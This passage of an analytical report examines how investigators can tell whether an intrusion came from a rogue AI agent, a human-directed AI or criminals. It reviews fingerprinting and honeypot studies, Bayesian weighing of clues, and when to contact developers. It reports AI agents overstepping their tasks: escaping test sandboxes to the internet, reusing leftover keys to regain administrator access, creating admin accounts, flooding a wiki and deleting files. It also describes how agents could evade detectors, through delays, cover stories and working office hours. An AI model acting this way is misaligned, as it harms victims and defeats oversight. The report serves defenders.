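Researchers have become good at telling agents from people, at least on their own test sites. For *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a website with small tasks, such as finding a button that appears only when the cursor passes over a panel, and recorded how six web agents, human visitors and ordinary crawlers handled them. Some agents could be identified because they described their own browser inconsistently. The agents from Google and Anthropic sent almost identical network requests but used the mouse and keyboard differently. A simple classifier that combined all these features identified every visitor correctly.

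It needed a fairly long visit to do so. After three requests, its F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was only a little above 60 percent. An agent that wants one figure from a statistics site may not send many more requests than that. If it goes through a service like urlquery.net, the site will record the service's browser instead of the agent's.

In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the model behind an agent from its clicks, scrolling and pauses. They recorded 14 models doing research on Wikipedia and shopping on Amazon, and reached F1 scores of up to 96 percent. When they changed the harness around the model, the score fell almost to chance. Training on both harnesses raised it to between 74 and 81 percent. Random delays between actions also made the classifier less accurate until the researchers retrained it on delayed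 sessions.

The classifier did much worse with models that weren't in its training data. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when the classifier had been trained on it, but when the researchers left it out, the classifier did worse than chance at flagging it as unfamiliar in three of the four sets of tasks. This is a serious limit for the cases here, because an unreleased prototype carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, and no outsider could have trained a classifier on its behavior.

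*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) reports more encouraging results for unfamiliar agents. Its classifier identified 50 agents from patterns in their encrypted traffic, without decrypting it, and its typical score stayed above 80 percent when the traffic included agents it had not seen. To use this method, an investigator would need to observe the agent's traffic, which the victim of a break-in often can't do.

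All three methods can identify the software that acted, but none can show whether a person ordered it to act. A Claude agent working for a criminal would move the mouse just like one that had strayed from its test. Someone who wanted an attack to look like an AI's could also simply use an AI to carry it out.

Defenders might be able to get the agent to explain itself. *Stinging the Swarm* (2026) describes a gate for industrial control systems that diverts hostile agents to a copy of the plant, where they can do no harm. The researchers tested it on 2,400 attacking agents in four equal groups, ranging from agents that made no effort to hide to agents with a rule against disclosure and a trained cover story. Talkative agents often identified themselves on a diagnostic form before the gate had even diverted them. Silent ones tended to attack most aggressively, so the decoy could record what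 they did. Only cautious agents that disclosed little and took few actions escaped both the form and the decoy.

This is one of the few techniques that could in principle reveal what an agent thought it was doing. But a criminal can also write a cover story, and claiming to have got lost while taking a test would be a convincing one. The agent might also be wrong about its situation, like the Claude model that persuaded itself it was still in a simulation. An answer that seems honest is therefore a good reason to contact a developer, but it does little to prove who gave the orders.

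The experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* before the Hugging Face attack had little confidence in timing as evidence of an AI attacker, because a capable AI could limit its activity to office hours and a slow-moving one might look normal anyway. The three who assessed behavioural clues preferred to examine what the intruder produced. One said that a human attacker might disguise a single function in a program, while an autonomous AI would disguise the whole codebase. The three also suggested looking for an attack that combined a state's level of skill with a trivial aim.

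Over-thoroughness seems overrated as a sign that nobody was directing the AI. People do the minimum because they get tired and bored, but an AI agent doesn't get tired even when it works for a criminal. The expert's example therefore helps distinguish an AI from a human, but does little to show whether anyone gave the AI orders. A mismatch between skill and aim is a better sign, and it fits the Medicare case well, where an agent broke into a government system for a figure on skin medicines. This sign was useful because skilled attackers used to be expensive, and nobody would have wasted one on such a target. It will become less reliable as capable agents get cheaper, because criminals will use them on such targets too.

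So far, the known agents have pursued test scores and statistics, and people overlooked the agents partly because these aims were so dull. One of the experts had warned of the opposite, that an AI might pursue something so alien that nobody would be watching for it.

### How much evidence is enough

Suppose an investigator initially gives rogue AI activity a probability of 1 in 10,000, or odds of 1 to 9,999. Reaching even odds would require evidence about 10,000 times more likely under a rogue AI than under the other explanations. No single clue a victim is likely to find is that strong. A good one might turn up in 60 percent of rogue AI cases and 3 percent of the others, for a likelihood ratio of 20. Three independent clues of that strength have a combined ratio of 8,000 (20 × 20 × 20), which raises the odds to 8,000 to 9,999, or a probability of 44 percent.

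| Independent clues worth 20 each | Starting from 1 in 10,000 | Starting from 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 1% |
| One | 0.2% | 17% |
| Two | 4% | 80% |
| Three | 44% | 99% |
| Four | 94% | 99.9% |

*Probability of rogue AI activity*

An investigator who starts by assuming a 1 in 100 chance that a rogue AI caused an incident needs two good clues to be fairly confident, and one who starts at 1 in 10,000 needs four. The available counts can't show which starting estimate is right, so two competent investigators could see the same two clues and reasonably disagree about whether a rogue AI is a likely cause or a remote possibility.

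Real clues are seldom independent. The two signs of a test at Hugging Face, for example, largely overlapped. If the second and third clues each multiply the odds by only 3 once the first is known, the combined factor falls from 8,000 to 180. The investigator who started from 1 in 10,000 then arrives at a probability of 2 percent, and the one who started from 1 in 100 arrives at 65 percent.

The speed and volume of commands can help show that an AI was involved, but not whether a human directed it. Imagine 10,000 incidents, of which one is a rogue AI, 99 are human-directed AI attacks, and 9,900 involve no AI. Suppose all 100 AI cases involve thousands of rapid, varied commands, and so do 50 of the others. An investigator who sees such commands can rule out the remaining 9,850 incidents, which raises the probability of a rogue AI from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 150. More evidence of this kind could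 at best rule out the 50 cases without AI. The probability would then be 1 in 100, and greater speed could not raise it further because the human-directed AI attacks were just as fast.

So proof that an AI was involved moves the investigator from the first column of the table to the second. After that, only evidence about whether someone ordered the AI to act matters. A clue that is 100 times more likely if no one gave an order than if someone did would bring the odds that the AI acted without orders to about even.

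The figure of 99 is invented and may be much too high. The comparisons with users whom Anthropic had acted against gave starting odds between 1 to 264 and 3 to 7, depending on which users are counted. At 3 to 7, a single clue that multiplied the odds by 20 would give a probability of about 90 percent, so Hugging Face may have been closer to the answer on 16 July than it could have known.

### Whether the cause matters to defenders

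There are reasonable arguments against investigating whether an AI was responsible. Rogue AI activity is rare as far as anyone knows, investigators are busy, and they would make the same repairs either way. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* makes the last point about the Hugging Face attack. Stolen service passwords caused much of the damage, and "the AI angle doesn't change the fix", which is to give accounts fewer permissions, make passwords expire quickly and monitor how software accounts behave.

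By 16 July, Hugging Face had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials it knew the intruder had taken. It did this without knowing whose agents were involved, and the repairs worked. *Signals in the Noise* reports that security teams generally don't record whether an attack involved AI, because the answer makes no difference to stopping it. That is reasonable for the teams, but it leaves gaps in the statistics.

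The argument is weaker where the activity continued until the developer acted. OpenAI's staff also made repairs before letting the tests resume on 7 July. According to OpenAI, agents had found another way onto the internet by 8 July. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts the models had created. They also had to stop the tests, because repairs alone had already failed once against agents that still had the same task and the same reason to look for a way around it.

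At DseWiki, the moderator spent tens of hours deleting pages over six weeks, according to Business Today (2026), but the main wave of posts ended only when OpenAI apparently shut the agents down. If so, the developer took a day to stop a wave that the moderator had been unable to stop in weeks. Locking the wiki would also have protected it, but probably not other wikis. Cormac Slade Byrd, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that the agents had tried many other sites before and after the period covered by the original report.

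A rogue agent with a known developer may be the easiest kind of intruder to stop, because the developer can switch it off and usually has good reason to. Catching a burglar is difficult and expensive, so nobody expects householders to investigate burglaries, even though an arrest protects the whole street and new locks protect only one house. Victims of a rogue agent have an easier option, but they lose it if they never consider whom to contact.

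The cause also matters when the agent is the victim's own, because the default explanation leads to the wrong fix. The retailer that changed its agent's password kept giving the agent the new one, and the insurance company would dismiss an engineer and keep the agent that deleted its files.

So the default explanation should stand when an intrusion came from outside, has ended, and used a vulnerability that has since been fixed. Investigators should look further if the activity returns after the fix, if similar incidents are appearing at other organisations, or if one of the victim's own agents could have been responsible.

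### When to suspect an AI, and what to check first

A check is worth making if the probability of a rogue AI, multiplied by the harm that finding it would prevent, outweighs the resources the check requires. This harm includes only what ordinary repairs would fail to prevent, so it is close to zero for a break-in that is over and large for an agent that is still running.

Suppose that harm is $500,000 and a forensic investigation costs $30,000 (all sums here are invented). At a probability of 1 in 10,000, it is worth spending up to $50, which would pay for a short look at some logs. The forensic investigation is worth paying for only if the probability is at least 6 percent. By the table above, an investigator who starts from 1 in 10,000 should wait for a third good clue before commissioning one, whereas one who starts from 1 in 100 needs only the first. Adding "rogue AI" to the list of possible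 causes is free, so cost is no reason to leave it off, but investigators must decide how much to spend on testing it.

The best simple check is whether any agent was using the affected account or machine at the time. Alibaba's team did this by comparing the firewall's alerts with its training records. A company can also check for agents that its employees run or that its suppliers have built into their products, if somebody keeps a list of them. It should do this early, before anyone restarts the machine.

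Checking whether an outage coincided with an agent's activity is informative either way. The company that has traced two of its last 30 unexplained outages to its own agents starts with odds of 1 to 14 that an agent caused the next one. Suppose 95 percent of outages caused by an agent coincide with the agent's activity, and 5 percent of other outages do. A match is then 19 times as likely if an agent was responsible, and raises the probability that one was to 58 percent. Without a match, the probability falls to 0.4 percent, and the team can go back to looking for faulty software. If there is a match, the team should read the agent's instructions next, since the timing can't show whether somebody asked for the deletion.

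If the company doesn't know what agents it has, it can look for connections from the affected machine to the companies that run AI models. Interviewees in *Signals in the Noise* rated this traffic as the most reliable sign currently available, because an agent that relies on a hosted model has to contact it for every step of its reasoning. Plenty of legitimate software makes the same connections, so this check works best on a machine that has no legitimate reason to make them. The connections won't appear if the agent runs entirely on hijacked hardware, or if the intruder's model runs elsewhere and controls the machine remotely.

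When an intruder comes from outside, investigators can easily message the AI developer suggested by the traces. A username, a server name or the title of a benchmark is enough reason to do so, even if the developer's involvement is much less likely than not, because the message accuses nobody. It should give exact times, addresses and some distinctive text so that the developer doesn't have to search through billions of runs. It should also ask whether the developer's own tests or training could be responsible, because a company told only about "an attacker" may search only its customers' accounts.

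The developer may not answer, or may not know. If an open-weight model is running on stolen computers, no developer can look up the answer, so the victim has only the weaker clues. In that case, recording the cause as "an AI agent, orders unknown" is more accurate than recording "criminals" or "rogue AI", and it gives investigators of later incidents something to match.
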